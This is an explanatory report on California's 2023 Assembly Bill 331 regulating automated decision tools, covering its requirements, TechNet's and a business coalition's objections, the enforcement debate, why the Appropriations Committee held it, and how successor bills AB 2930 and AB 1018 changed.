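# TechNet's opposition to California's AB 331 on automated decision tools

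## What AB 331 would have required, and the case for it

AB 331 was a 2023 California Assembly bill on software that uses artificial intelligence to decide, or largely decide, matters such as who gets a job, an apartment or a medical treatment. Its author was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assemblymember from Orinda. TechNet, a technology trade association, testified against the bill and signed an opposition letter that the California Chamber of Commerce had written for a coalition of business groups. Two committees passed the bill in April 2023. A third, the Assembly Appropriations Committee, held it on 18 May, and the full Assembly never voted on it.

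### What counted as an automated decision tool

The bill applied to automated decision tools, or ADTs. Its last version, the California Legislature's *AB-331 Automated decision tools* (2023), defined an ADT as a system or service that used AI and was specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make consequential decisions or to be a "controlling factor" in making them. The definition of AI covered nearly any software that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, so the bill's scope was limited mainly by the requirement about a tool's purpose.

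The bill defined a consequential decision as one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's life in any of eleven areas: employment, education, housing, essential utilities, family planning, health care, financial services, criminal justice, legal services, voting, and access to benefits or the assignment of penalties. Education included software that detects cheating, and employment included the automated allocation of tasks.

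Suppose a software company sells a program that reads résumés and ranks applicants, and a retailer with 400 employees uses it on online applications. The program is an ADT because the company built and sold it for hiring. The software company is the developer, the bill's term for a person, company or agency that designs, codes or produces an ADT, or substantially modifies an AI system to serve as one. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the ADT to make a consequential decision. A retailer that reworked a general language model to rank its own applicants would have had the duties of both a developer and a deployer. A recruiter who pasted résumés into an ordinary chatbot would probably have fallen outside the bill, since nobody had made or modified the chatbot for hiring.

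The bill left "controlling factor" undefined. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), describes this flexibility as useful and suggests reading the term to mean that the tool's output ultimately determines the decision, so that a significantly different output would have produced a different result. Its example is a credit score that could outweigh everything else in a home loan application. On that reading, the résumé program is a controlling factor if the retailer interviews only the twenty applicants the program ranks highest. The answer is much less clear if a recruiter reads every résumé and treats the rank as one hint among several. A good deal of real hiring software falls somewhere between those two cases.

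### The duties

AB 331 would first have required developers and deployers each to complete an impact assessment, a documented evaluation of the tool, by 1 January 2025 and every year after that. They would also have had to complete one as soon as feasible after any update that changed the tool's use, key functions or expected outcomes. Both would have had to describe the tool's purpose, its outputs and how they feed into decisions, the kinds of personal data it processes, how people use or monitor it, and its potential adverse impacts by sex, race, age, disability and other listed characteristics. Developers would also have had to describe what they had done about the risks of discrimination they knew of. Deployers would have had to describe their own safeguards, how the tool had been or would be checked for validity, and whether they were using it as the developer intended.

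The retailer needed information from the company for that last comparison. The bill therefore required developers to give deployers a statement of the tool's intended uses and documentation of its known limitations, the type of data used to train it, and how the developer had evaluated it before sale. Trade secrets were exempt. The bill did not prescribe a statistical test, set a threshold for an unacceptable disparity or require an outside auditor, so each company would have chosen its own method for examining its tool.

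Within 60 days of finishing an assessment, the developer or deployer would have had to send it to California's Civil Rights Department, which enforces the state's employment and housing discrimination law, or face a fine. The department could have shared assessments with other state bodies.

The retailer would also have had to tell each applicant, at or before the time it used the program, that an automated decision tool would make the decision or be a controlling factor in it. The notice would have had to include the tool's purpose, the retailer's contact details, and a plain-language description of the tool, including which parts of the process involved a human.

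The right to an alternative was narrower than the right to notice. It applied only if the retailer based the decision *solely* on the tool's output and an alternative was technically feasible. An applicant whom a recruiter turned down after looking at the program's ranking could not have asked for a different selection process, even if the ranking had decided the outcome in practice. The retailer could also have asked for enough information to identify the applicant and the decision, and would not have had to offer an alternative if the applicant declined to give it.

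Developers and deployers also had to run a governance program: reasonable administrative and technical safeguards against foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, scaled to the organization's size and resources and to the cost of the available methods. At least one employee had to be in charge of it, with authority to tell the employer that a tool broke the law, and the employer then had to look into the complaint promptly. The program included a yearly review of compliance, and the organization had to keep its assessments for two years. It also had to publish a summary of the ADTs it used or sold and of how it managed their risks. (The drafting was not flawless. An April amendment meant to correct a cross-reference left the developer's program responsible for the notice rules, which bound only deployers, and dropped the assessment rules, which did bind developers.)

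Finally, the bill would have banned deployers from using an ADT that resulted in algorithmic discrimination. It defined this as unjustified differential treatment or impacts that the tool contributed to and that disfavor people because of race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic protected by state law. From 2026, a person harmed by such discrimination could have sued the deployer. The committee staff called the ban the only policy outcome that the bill prescribed, and the rest of the text does mostly concern what companies must examine, write down and disclose. The ban did not cover developers, so if the résumé program rejected older applicants without justification, the retailer would have violated it but the software company would not have.

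Deployers with fewer than 25 employees would have been exempt from the impact assessment and the governance program, unless their tool had affected more than 999 people a year as of the end of the previous calendar year. Exempt deployers would still have had to notify applicants, offer an alternative process where the conditions applied, and comply with the ban. Developers had no such exemption, so even a ten-person startup selling the résumé program would have had to assess it every year.

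### The supporters' case

At the bill's first hearing, on 11 April 2023, Bauer-Kahan argued mainly that an assessment would find bias early enough for the company to fix it (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2023). She said that most of the time, a new tool in its first form "probably will be discriminatory because people build these things." She denied any intent to hinder innovation and said that companies already doing such assessments were helping her make the requirement feasible. She also argued that human hiring is biased enough that a corrected tool might bring more women into fields where they are scarce.

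Her evidence on the scale of the problem was weaker. She told the committee that half of companies were using these tools to make consequential decisions, and credited the figure to the committee's analysis. But the analysis cites a McKinsey survey in which 50 percent of organizations reported using AI of some kind, not specifically for consequential decisions.

AB 331 was modeled on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in October 2022. In a press release, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan’s AB 331 Regulating Automated Decision Tools Passes Committee* (2023), Bauer-Kahan's office presented the bill as building on the Blueprint to make California the first state with a standard against algorithmic bias. The privacy committee's staff matched four of the Blueprint's five principles to parts of the bill. They matched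 impact assessments to safe and effective systems, and the governance program and the ban to protection from algorithmic discrimination. They matched the notice requirement to the principle of notice and explanation, and the alternative process to the principle that people should be able to opt out and reach a human. The bill left out the fifth principle, data privacy, which earlier California laws had addressed at length.

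The bill followed the Blueprint less closely than the word "model" suggests. According to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 331* (2023), the Blueprint was considerably more extensive and discussed in detail how to collect data on disparate impacts by race or religion, which the bill did not fully take up. This gap matters for the supporters' best example.

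The California-Hawaii State Conference of the NAACP and Bauer-Kahan both cited a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. The algorithm used health care spending as a proxy for need. Black patients spent less, in part because more of them were poor, so the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients, and they missed out on care. The example is a good argument for assessing tools before they cause harm, because the bias could arise without intent and no single patient could have seen the pattern. But whether an AB 331 assessment would have caught the bias depends on the hospital's method. Comparing equally sick patients by race would have revealed it, while checking whether the scores predicted spending might have suggested that the tool worked well.

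Taneicia Herring, who testified for the NAACP conference, said Amazon had tried to use historical data to develop an algorithm for hiring software engineers, and that an analysis of its results found it disproportionately rejected women. The bill would have made roughly this kind of analysis routine. Herring's other example was COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. She said judges cannot fully see how the program arrives at a score, so a defendant may be unable to contest it.

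The committee staff added their own examples of failures, some more relevant to the bill than others. In Michigan, a state system wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. AB 331 covered access to benefits, and a yearly review of the tool's validity might have helped, but the ban on discrimination would not have applied because the fault was plain error. The staff also cited a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which is hard to count as a consequential decision under the bill.

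At the hearing, Assemblymember Bill Essayli said existing law already forbids discrimination by sex, age or race, and asked whether that applied regardless of whether a human or an algorithm did it. Bauer-Kahan answered that the bill would make companies act in advance. Under existing law, she said, a person can bring a claim only if there is a serious disparate impact and they know it happened. Essayli commended her intent but still objected. He thought Amazon could be sued under current law, and he disliked the bill's new right to sue.

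A week later, the Judiciary Committee's staff partly agreed with Essayli. They imagined two applicants, Juan Soto and John Smith, with nearly identical résumés. If an employer reads both and rejects Soto because of his name, Soto may already have a claim under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. If screening software rejects him instead, AB 331 would have given him a claim, though the staff thought existing law arguably did too. They still favored the bill because it would stop employers from blaming the tool.

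Essayli was largely right that algorithmic discrimination was already illegal, but Bauer-Kahan had the stronger argument about detecting it. Soto never sees Smith's résumé, and without notice he may not know that software screened him out. Even with notice, he would have learned only that a tool was in use. The evidence of a pattern would have been in the assessment, which the bill would have sent to the Civil Rights Department without requiring that applicants see it.

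### From introduction to the suspense file

When Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 331 on 30 January 2023, it only stated an intent to legislate on four of the Blueprint's principles. An amendment on 16 March added the working text, which would have applied only to private parties and required an analysis of adverse impacts only by sex, race and ethnicity. A second amendment, on 30 March, added more characteristics and extended the bill to state and local agencies.

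The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee heard the bill on 11 April. Its chair, Jesse Gabriel, announced a vote of 7 to 2 but left the roll open for absent members, and the final count was 8 to 3, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 331*, a log of official actions. By then, four organizations had registered support, and nineteen business associations, including TechNet, had registered opposition. After technical amendments on 13 April, the Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 18 April, also by 8 to 3. The changes it called for, added the next day, narrowed who could sue and removed a clause that would have barred cities and counties from making their own rules on impact assessments.

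The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which usually puts bills that would cost the state more than a set amount on a list called the suspense file. The committee takes up the whole list at one later hearing, without further testimony, and either passes each bill on or holds it in committee. It can hold a bill without a recorded vote against it. AB 331 went onto the file on 17 May, and the committee held it the following day.

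California's legislative sessions last two years. Under the state constitution, a bill introduced in the first year has until 31 January of the second to pass the house where it began. AB 331 missed that deadline and died on 31 January 2024.

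## What TechNet argued, and how well its objections fit the bill

Lia Nitake, TechNet's deputy executive director, testified against AB 331 at the hearing on 11 April 2023, right after Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce. According to the CalMatters transcript, Nitake endorsed Daylami's comments, called the bill's goal important, and added only one objection. Several bills and two regulators were dealing with the same issue, and TechNet worried about "how these laws and regulations will align or conflict."

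TechNet does not seem to have published a separate letter or statement on the bill. The rest of its position comes from Daylami's testimony and from the coalition letter of 4 April, which Daylami signed on behalf of all the groups. Trade associations often divide up work like this. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's summary of its positions that month (CCIA, 2023) lists one joint letter by the Chamber and another by TechNet, neither of them on AB 331. TechNet therefore put its name to every argument in the coalition letter, but only the point about overlapping rules is clearly one it chose for itself.

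### The coalition's main argument

Eighteen associations signed the letter, which CCIA posted as *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023). The privacy committee's staff counted nineteen opponents because the California Apartment Association also opposed the bill, in a separate letter. Most of the signatories represented industries other than technology, including bankers, credit unions, grocers, retailers and food producers, and the letter's examples mostly concern businesses that use ADTs rather than companies that build them. The coalition wrote five days after the 30 March amendments and said it was still collecting feedback from members.

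Its main argument was that people make biased decisions with or without software, and that software might reduce the bias. If the law makes these tools expensive or legally risky, employers and lenders may stick with human judgment that is no fairer. The coalition also listed more ordinary benefits, such as fewer errors, faster access to credit and better fraud detection. The best evidence of benefits actually came from the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who cited a breast cancer screening system that matched radiologists as a second reader in a test on more than 275,000 cases. (That is evidence of accuracy, though, not of fairness.)

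Bauer-Kahan also thought good tools could make decisions less biased, so the disagreement was about whether her bill would hinder their use. The coalition gave no example of a company that had delayed or dropped a useful tool because of an assessment rule. An employer who wanted to show that a résumé program was fairer than its recruiters would need much the same analysis by sex and race that AB 331 required. The coalition's argument is stronger against requirements that add cost without improving that analysis, so its strength depends largely on the specific complaints.

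In April 2023, Assemblymember Essayli argued that existing discrimination law made the bill unnecessary. The letter did not make that argument, though CalChamber's *Automated Decision-Making Tools* has since made a version of it.

### Scope

The coalition thought the definition of a consequential decision was far too broad. It argued that any of the eleven areas could have justified its own law, and the bill defined none of them narrowly. A decision could qualify if its effect related to the "impact of" an area such as employment, or to access, cost, terms or availability.

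In its letter, the coalition described a small business that uses software to judge whether it is ready to expand or needs more staff, and said this would presumably be a use of an automated decision tool. It asked whether the same would be true of a business that checks its appointment calendar to see whether it can offer someone a service or a job interview by a certain date.

The calendar example falls outside the bill's definition of an ADT, which had to be "specifically developed and marketed," or specifically modified, for consequential decisions. Companies sell ordinary calendars for keeping track of time, and a business that turns an applicant away because Thursday is full does not change that purpose. The coalition had paraphrased this part of the definition earlier in the same section of its letter. The California Legislature's *Automated decision tools* (2023) kept the wording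 after the first round of April amendments. The expansion example is a little better, since software could be sold for workforce planning. But AB 331 required notice to the person who was the subject of a decision, and a forecast that a shop needs two more workers is not about a particular person.

BSA | The Software Alliance, another trade group, which represents business software companies including Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, made the point more effectively. In a letter to the chair of the Appropriations Committee on 15 May, BSA (2023) pointed to tools that help health care providers schedule appointments. Vendors develop and market such tools for clinics, and scheduling affects the availability of care. The bill's purpose test would not necessarily have excluded these tools, so whether the bill covered them would have depended on whether their effect on patients was material. Software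 that decides which patient sees an oncologist this week could easily meet that standard, while software that sends reminders probably would not.

BSA also worried about security software that blocks a student from logging in to a financial aid account because the connection looks risky. The bill covered "access to benefits or services" without specifying whether that meant eligibility for aid or logging in to the account.

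The committee staff's reading of the bill supports the complaint about breadth. They thought a system that schedules fast-food workers' shifts would likely be an automated decision tool, because the bill listed automated task allocation under employment. BSA argued that such a system should not carry the same obligations as a hiring tool. Covering it is defensible, since shifts determine how much hourly workers earn, but it is quite different from the hiring and medical examples that supporters used to promote the bill.

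BSA proposed replacing "impact of," "access to" and "availability of" with narrower language such as "eligibility for." The coalition asked for narrowing but offered no wording. Neither group obtained a change. The Judiciary Committee's staff noted that the privacy committee had made "minimal amendments" and saw no need to revisit that committee's policy decisions, since their own committee's job was enforcement. The coalition was right that the bill covered a lot of fairly low-stakes software, although the coalition's examples were poor.

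### Small businesses

The letter's claim that the bill applied to "businesses of all sizes" was literally true but misleading, because the letter did not mention the exemption for deployers with fewer than 25 employees, which was already in the version the coalition was criticizing. The privacy committee's staff cited that exemption in response to the complaint that yearly assessments would burden small firms.

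Exempt businesses would still have had some duties, such as giving notice, but not the expensive ones, the assessment and the governance program. The coalition also warned that fines could ruin a small business, but the bill's $10,000 administrative fine was for failing to submit a required assessment, so a business exempt from the assessment could not have owed it.

The exemption had limits that the coalition could have criticized. A ten-person company that screened 20 applicants a week would have exceeded the cap of 999 people a year. A company with 30 employees would have had no exemption, however few people its tool affected. Daylami argued at the hearing that many smaller businesses lack the expertise to do assessments or the money to hire someone, which is a reasonable point for companies like these.

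The bigger gap concerned developers, who matter most to an association of technology companies. Even the Legislature's last version of the bill did not exempt small developers. This would have been TechNet's best small-business argument, but neither Nitake nor the coalition made it. The Judiciary Committee's staff may also have missed the gap, because their analysis wrongly said the exemption covered developers too.

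CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a coalition letter on TechNet's website, repeats the "all sizes" phrase in opposing AB 331's 2025 successor.

### What developers and deployers could know

The coalition objected that developers and deployers, who had to write separate assessments, would each lack information the other had. A retailer may not understand how its résumé-ranking program works, and the software company may not know how the retailer has configured it or how much weight recruiters give its rankings. Yet the bill required both to analyze potential adverse impacts, which depend on both the program's design and its use.

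The bill partly addressed the objection for deployers by requiring developers to document a tool's limitations, training data and testing, and the committee staff suggested that Bauer-Kahan consider requiring more. Developers had no matching right to information from deployers, and an April amendment seems to have made their position worse. The staff had proposed that developers analyze potential impacts "from the use of" the tool, but the text printed on 13 April referred to "the deployer's use," and that wording stayed in the final version. Read literally, it would have required a company with 500 customers to analyze how each of them used its product. This may have been a drafting mistake, since the staff described the change as a clarification, but it made the coalition's objection stronger than it was when the coalition wrote.

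BSA supported assessments by both developers and deployers, so the software industry was not uniformly against the bill's central requirement. BSA wanted each assessment limited to what the company could reasonably know. Developers, for example, would describe the data they had used to train a tool, not the data their customers later fed into it. BSA also noticed a problem that the coalition had missed. The bill required an analysis of impacts by genetic information, among other characteristics, but a bank does not normally have its customers' genetic information. To test a lending tool directly for genetic discrimination, the bank would have to start collecting data that most people would prefer it not to have.

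The coalition also called the rule on reassessing a tool after significant updates ambiguous, and BSA warned that frequent assessments would become less thorough. BSA wanted a new assessment only when the tool's purpose materially changed. That rule would be clearer but could miss serious problems. If the software company retrains its résumé program on new data, the purpose is still to rank applicants, but the program may start rejecting different people. Under BSA's proposal, nobody would have to check for that until the next yearly assessment.

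### Confidentiality

The coalition wanted the assessments exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents, and wanted limits on sharing them between agencies. It argued that without these protections, assessments could become "litigation bait" and companies would be less candid in writing them.

This was one of the coalition's better arguments, because AB 331 let companies choose their own methods. A company that expected plaintiffs' lawyers to read its assessment would have a reason to choose a test that was unlikely to find much. The coalition gave the bill slightly too much credit when it acknowledged that the bill protected trade secrets. That clause covered only the documentation that developers gave to deployers, not the assessments that both sent to the Civil Rights Department.

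The committee staff were not persuaded, replying that secrecy could make it harder for the public and the government to respond to problems with ADTs. They left it to Bauer-Kahan to find a balance. Withholding an assessment also has a real drawback, because it might be the only document that shows how a tool treats different groups.

BSA suggested that companies keep their assessments and hand them over when a regulator asks, as many privacy laws require. This would probably encourage more candor, but the regulator would need a reason to ask, and the harm in the supporters' hospital example was invisible from outside. AB 331 never adopted this approach or a Public Records Act exemption. By July 2025, AB 1018 had both, with disclosure to the Attorney General on request, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

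### Notice and alternatives

One of the coalition's examples was an emergency room that uses software to decide which patients to treat first. The bill's notice rule made no exception for emergencies. Daylami asked the committee to imagine a hospital stopping lifesaving treatment to tell a patient about the tool and offer a chance to opt out.

This objection was sound as applied to notice, because a hospital cannot notify an unconscious patient. The committee staff agreed that Bauer-Kahan might want to clarify the rule for emergencies. The objection was much weaker as applied to opting out. The right to an alternative applied only if the decision was based solely on the tool's output, so it would not have applied where a nurse or doctor made the final decision. The problem was also easy to fix while keeping notice in ordinary cases. No April amendment fixed it, though AB 1018 later included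 exceptions for medical emergencies.

The coalition also complained that the bill did not define "technically feasible," the condition under which an alternative had to be offered. The Apartment Association's letter, which the Judiciary Committee's staff quoted, illustrates why this mattered. The association said landlords use credit and eviction reports to judge whether applicants can pay the rent, and would lack the capacity to run a second process for those who opted out.

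Many landlords could have avoided the issue by having a person weigh the report alongside other information, since the decision would then not rest solely on the tool. The association had a point about landlords who did rely on a tool alone, because reading applications by hand is technically feasible even if it takes far too long. The bill made cost a factor in whether a governance program was reasonable, but not in the right to an alternative.

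### Overlapping rules

Nitake's own objection concerned other bills and regulators, and the part about bills was weak. The coalition letter refers to at least five bills, including AB 331, but its footnote describes only three others. One would have had the state's technology department inventory the high-risk systems that agencies used. Another would have created a state office to guide agencies' use of AI. The third would have set up a working group to report to the Legislature and recommend a definition of AI. As the letter describes them, none would have imposed duties on private companies, so it is hard to see how a business could have faced conflicting requirements from them and AB 331. The most plausible conflict was over the definition of AI.

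The regulators were a more serious concern. Proposition 24, which voters passed in 2020, required rules on people's rights to opt out of automated decisions and to get information about how those decisions work. The California Privacy Protection Agency had to write those rules. In the spring of 2023 it had just finished collecting preliminary comments and had not released a draft. The Civil Rights Council, the Civil Rights Department's rulemaking body, had published draft changes to its employment regulations to cover automated decision systems. A retailer that used a program to screen résumés could therefore expect three sets of rules, from AB 331, the agency and the council.

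The committee staff accepted this point and suggested that Bauer-Kahan clarify the boundaries between her bill and the agencies' rules. She did not do so in April, and the amendments of 19 April allowed more overlap because they removed the bar on local assessment rules. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought local governments should be encouraged to look into the issue.

TechNet was right to expect overlap, particularly in hiring. The privacy agency's mandate covered opt-outs and explanations of a tool's logic, while AB 331 had its own notice requirement and right to an alternative. The retailer might have had to explain the same program to applicants twice and handle two kinds of opt-out request, while also following the council's employment rules. That would be wasteful, but such duties do not conflict, since a business could usually meet both by following the stricter one. The coalition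 did not identify any two requirements that a company could not have met together.

Relying on the regulators would also have left gaps. The council was writing rules for employment, and the privacy agency's mandate concerned businesses. AB 331 would have covered a state agency that uses software to decide who gets unemployment benefits, or a county agency that scores defendants before trial, but neither regulator's rules would have.

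## The dispute over lawsuits and fines, and why the bill was held

The coalition put enforcement first in its letter, ahead of scope, assessments and notice. It objected mainly to the private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a violation instead of leaving enforcement to public authorities.

### What people could sue over

The coalition was criticizing the 30 March version of the bill, which would have let anyone sue a developer or deployer from 2026 for violating any part of it. According to the privacy committee's staff, a winning plaintiff could have received compensatory damages (money for actual losses), injunctive relief (a court order to do something or stop doing it), declaratory relief (a formal ruling on whether the business broke the law) and legal costs. A job applicant could have sued the retailer for omitting its contact details from its notice, or the software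 company for not sending its assessment to the Civil Rights Department.

The bill also gave businesses a right to cure. Anyone seeking an injunction had to give the business 45 days' written notice, and the claim for an injunction failed if the business fixed the violation in that time and stated in writing that no further violations would occur.

The coalition called this right "inadequate and illusory." It was correct that a cure blocked only an injunction. A plaintiff could still seek damages and legal costs, and the cure did not affect the department's fines. The coalition also thought no company could realistically promise never to break such a broad and vague law again. That is a fair reading, because the bill did not limit the promise to the violation in the notice.

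The 13 April version of the bill kept these terms. Five days later, the Judiciary Committee's staff called the right to sue "arguably unduly expansive, and impractical." They thought people should be able to sue over discrimination that hurt them, but doubted that an applicant would know whether a company had filed its assessment. They also saw little reason to let people sue companies they might never deal with.

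Bauer-Kahan proposed amendments to match, and the California Legislature's text of 19 April narrowed the private right of action to algorithmic discrimination. A person could sue only a deployer, and had to prove that the deployer's use of the tool resulted in discrimination that caused them actual harm. The bill's official summary still mentioned suits against developers, but the operative text did not. The staff explained that the harm requirement would exclude someone who used a tool only to show that it was biased. That is a drawback, because sending in matched applications is one of the few ways an outsider could detect bias.

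Bauer-Kahan also reworded the ban to forbid deployers from using a tool that "results in" algorithmic discrimination, rather than using one in a manner that "contributes to" it. The change was smaller than it seems, because the definition of algorithmic discrimination still covered unjustified treatment to which a tool "contributes."

The Attorney General and local public attorneys would have enforced the rest of the bill. They could have sought injunctions, declaratory relief and legal costs, but not damages. The right to cure now applied to their suits instead of private ones. Companies could use it even when they repeated a violation they had already cured, which the earlier text had ruled out. But they had to sign the promise under penalty of perjury, which strengthened the coalition's objection to it.

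The amendments mattered a good deal to TechNet, an association of technology companies, because members that only sold tools would have faced no private suits under the amended bill. Members that used the tools on their own applicants could still have faced them. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought the changes might have "at least partially addressed" opponents' concern. TechNet was still a registered opponent on 18 April, when the committee took up the amendments.

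### How large the fines could have grown

Apart from the lawsuits, a developer or deployer that failed to send the Civil Rights Department a required assessment could have been fined up to $10,000 per violation, and each day the tool was used without a submitted assessment would have counted as a separate violation. If the retailer used its résumé program for 30 days after the deadline without submitting one, it could have owed up to $300,000. For a full year, the maximum would have been $3.65 million. The Judiciary Committee's staff acknowledged that the penalties were high but thought them arguably justifiable, given how much the bill depended on the assessments.

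The coalition feared that the state might count any single deficiency in an assessment as a violation and then multiply the fine by the number of people the tool had affected. On that reading, one flaw in the assessment of a program that had screened 1,000 applicants could have cost $10 million.

The fine clause does not support the multiplication, because it counted days of use, not people. It also applied only to the section on submitting assessments, so an inadequate notice could not have led to a fine. To owe $10 million, the retailer would have had to use the program for 1,000 days, or nearly three years, without submitting an assessment. The daily count was the more realistic way for a fine to become very large, but the coalition did not mention it in its letter.

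The worry about a single deficiency is more plausible. The bill defined an impact assessment as an evaluation that met the bill's listed criteria. For example, if the retailer's document left out the analysis of veterans, the department could have argued that the retailer had not submitted an impact assessment and that daily fines had been accumulating since the deadline. The privacy committee's staff suggested that Bauer-Kahan define a violation more fully, but neither round of April amendments did so. Requiring the department to point out defects and allow time to fix them would have solved most of the problem.

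Before the amendments of 19 April, the number of people affected did matter for private suits. If a retailer had sent a defective notice to a thousand applicants, each could have sued. But the bill set no fixed payment per person, so each applicant would have needed to show a loss, and the retailer's legal costs might well have exceeded the damages. The amendments removed private suits over notices.

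The coalition also compared the $10,000 fine with those in California's consumer privacy law, which are at most $2,500, or $7,500 for an intentional violation. The figures are right, but the comparison means little without an account of how each law counts violations. A $2,500 fine for each of 1,000 customers would total $2.5 million, while AB 331's fine for one late day would have been at most $10,000. The better criticism is that AB 331 had no lower maximum for honest mistakes, so a company that misunderstood the filing rule would have faced the same limit as one that ignored it.

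### Public or private enforcement

The coalition also based its broader argument on the privacy law. Companies were still working to comply with that law five years after the Legislature passed it, and lawmakers and voters had limited private suits and left enforcement largely to a state agency and the Attorney General. The coalition wanted the same restraint for AB 331 because the technology was changing and the duties were new.

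Jaime Huff of the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that signed the letter, objected to private suits for a different reason. She told Capitol Weekly, a publication on California politics, that they let people make a living from violations and that businesses pass the cost on to consumers. Enforcement by someone like the Attorney General would be "fine," she said, because it is not for profit.

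Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the same publication that bills often lose their provisions for private lawsuits because of industry opposition. She said a bill without strong enforcement is "just a lot of pretty words."

The business groups' support for public enforcement had limits. At the hearing on 11 April, the privacy committee also considered AB 1546, which would have given the Attorney General five years instead of one to sue under the privacy law. Daylami and Huff testified against that bill and Nitake registered TechNet's opposition, according to the CalMatters transcript. Daylami argued that early action puts businesses on notice and that penalties could build up over five years. Stacey Schesser, a supervising deputy attorney general, said one year was too short for cases that can require subpoenas and technical testing. A group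 can consistently prefer public enforcement and want short deadlines, but it is then asking for fairly light enforcement, which somewhat supports Tsukayama's worry.

Assemblymember Joe Patterson, who opposed AB 331, thought that bias in these tools was usually unintentional and that the technology was too new for this much liability. Josh Lowenthal, a former president of a company with 40 million monthly online users, supported the bill. But he expected the tools would never be perfect, and he hoped Bauer-Kahan would let companies fix problems after being notified of them.

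Bauer-Kahan replied that the impact assessment was itself a corrective mechanism. She also pointed to the right to cure and said she was discussing a broader one with opponents.

Her reply works for bias that a company catches before it hurts anyone, but it does not fully answer Lowenthal. Suppose the retailer learns from its assessment that the program has been rejecting older applicants without justification for six months. Fixing the program helps future applicants, but the retailer may still owe damages to those already rejected, and the bill gave it no credit for finding the problem. This is defensible because those applicants may have lost jobs, but it also gives companies a reason not to look very hard for bias. The closest thing to a grace period was the year between the deadline for the first assessments and the date private suits could begin.

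Later in 2023, Bauer-Kahan told Capitol Weekly that she wanted the bill to have "teeth" but was open to negotiating how to achieve this.

### Why the committee held the bill

The Civil Rights Department estimated that it would need $17 million to $20 million a year for 45 to 60 permanent employees to receive assessments and handle fines, according to the Appropriations Committee staff's analysis of 17 May. The department had no reliable estimate of how many organizations would file assessments, so the staff called the figures "somewhat speculative." They expected the fines to bring in an unknown but probably significant amount.

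The other costs were tiny by comparison. The staff estimated that the new perjury clause, which created a crime, would cost the courts about $80,000 a year if five cases went to two-day trials. Nearly all the expense therefore came from requiring the department to receive every assessment and fine those who did not file. BSA proposed letting companies keep their assessments until a regulator asked for them, which would probably have saved much of that money.

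Bauer-Kahan blamed the state's budget deficit, then $32 billion. Titus Wu reported in *California's Work on AI Laws Stalls Amid Fiscal, Tech Concerns* that she believed the bill had strong Democratic support and would have passed in a better year. Even a $20 million cost is less than a tenth of one percent of that deficit. But Bloomberg Law's *California Kills AI Bills but Social Media Restrictions Advance* (2023) reported that the Assembly and Senate appropriations committees were deciding on more than 1,000 bills that week, and small costs add up across that many bills.

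Lobbyists said the bill was held because of its own flaws. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association that had signed the coalition letter, told Wu that the definition of AI was broad enough to cover an Excel spreadsheet. That may be true of the definition alone, but an ordinary spreadsheet, like the coalition's appointment calendar, would not have met the bill's purpose test. Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, another opponent, said some lawmakers shared the industry's doubts about whether companies could comply. His claim is more relevant to the committee's decision, though Wu does not name those lawmakers.

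Both explanations suited the people who gave them. Bauer-Kahan planned to reintroduce the bill, and a budget problem would not discredit its policy. The lobbyists wanted her to narrow the bill before she reintroduced it.

A narrower bill that failed in the same week makes the cost explanation more credible. SB 313, Senator Bill Dodd's proposal for a state AI office, which the coalition letter had cited, concerned only state agencies. Dodd also attributed its failure to cost. The comparison is imperfect because the Senate's appropriations committee handled SB 313, and Bloomberg Law reported intense business opposition to the AI proposals generally. Still, it suggests that an AI bill could fail that May even without a private right of action.

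Other bills survived despite industry opposition. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed AB 316, which would have required human drivers in self-driving trucks, over the objections of the autonomous vehicle industry. The Senate Appropriations Committee passed SB 287, on social media platforms' liability for harm to children, after limiting it to children under 16. That bill relied on suits by public prosecutors. The Assembly committee could also have amended AB 331, removing much of its cost by dropping the filing requirement. It held the bill instead, which is some evidence that cost was not the committee's only concern.

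The committee published no reasons for holding the bill. The bill was expensive for the state and had many organized opponents, but the available evidence doesn't show how much weight members gave to either. Both probably mattered, because a costly bill with that much opposition was easy to hold in a deficit year.

No evidence separates TechNet's influence from the coalition's. The Appropriations Committee's staff described the opponents as a long list of mostly business interests and quoted the joint letter without naming TechNet. Neither Bloomberg Law article mentions TechNet. Other groups were more visible afterward. For example, the California Apartment Association, a landlords' group, cited its own opposition in the headline of its announcement, *Bill regulating AI tools in rental housing halted amid CAA opposition* (2023).

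Bloomberg Law observed that the hold would let two state regulators keep writing rules without worrying about conflicting new laws. This is the closest match to TechNet's own argument. Nitake had raised that possible conflict at the hearing. But the article presented the benefit to regulators as a likely result of the hold, not the committee's reason for it.

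## How the same dispute shaped AB 2930 and AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan reintroduced her proposal twice, as AB 2930 in February 2024 and as AB 1018 in February 2025. Both bills got further than AB 331, but neither became law. AB 1018 changed so much that its last version would not have required anyone to assess a tool for bias.

| | AB 331 (19 April 2023) | AB 2930 (February–August 2024) | AB 1018 (10 April 2025) | AB 1018 (28 August 2026) |
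|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Eleven | Several at first, only employment by the end | Fourteen | Seven |
| Who must assess | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers | Developers, plus outside auditors for developers and larger deployers | Nobody |
| Notice | Before the decision | Before the decision | Before and after every decision | General notice before; individual notice after an adverse outcome |
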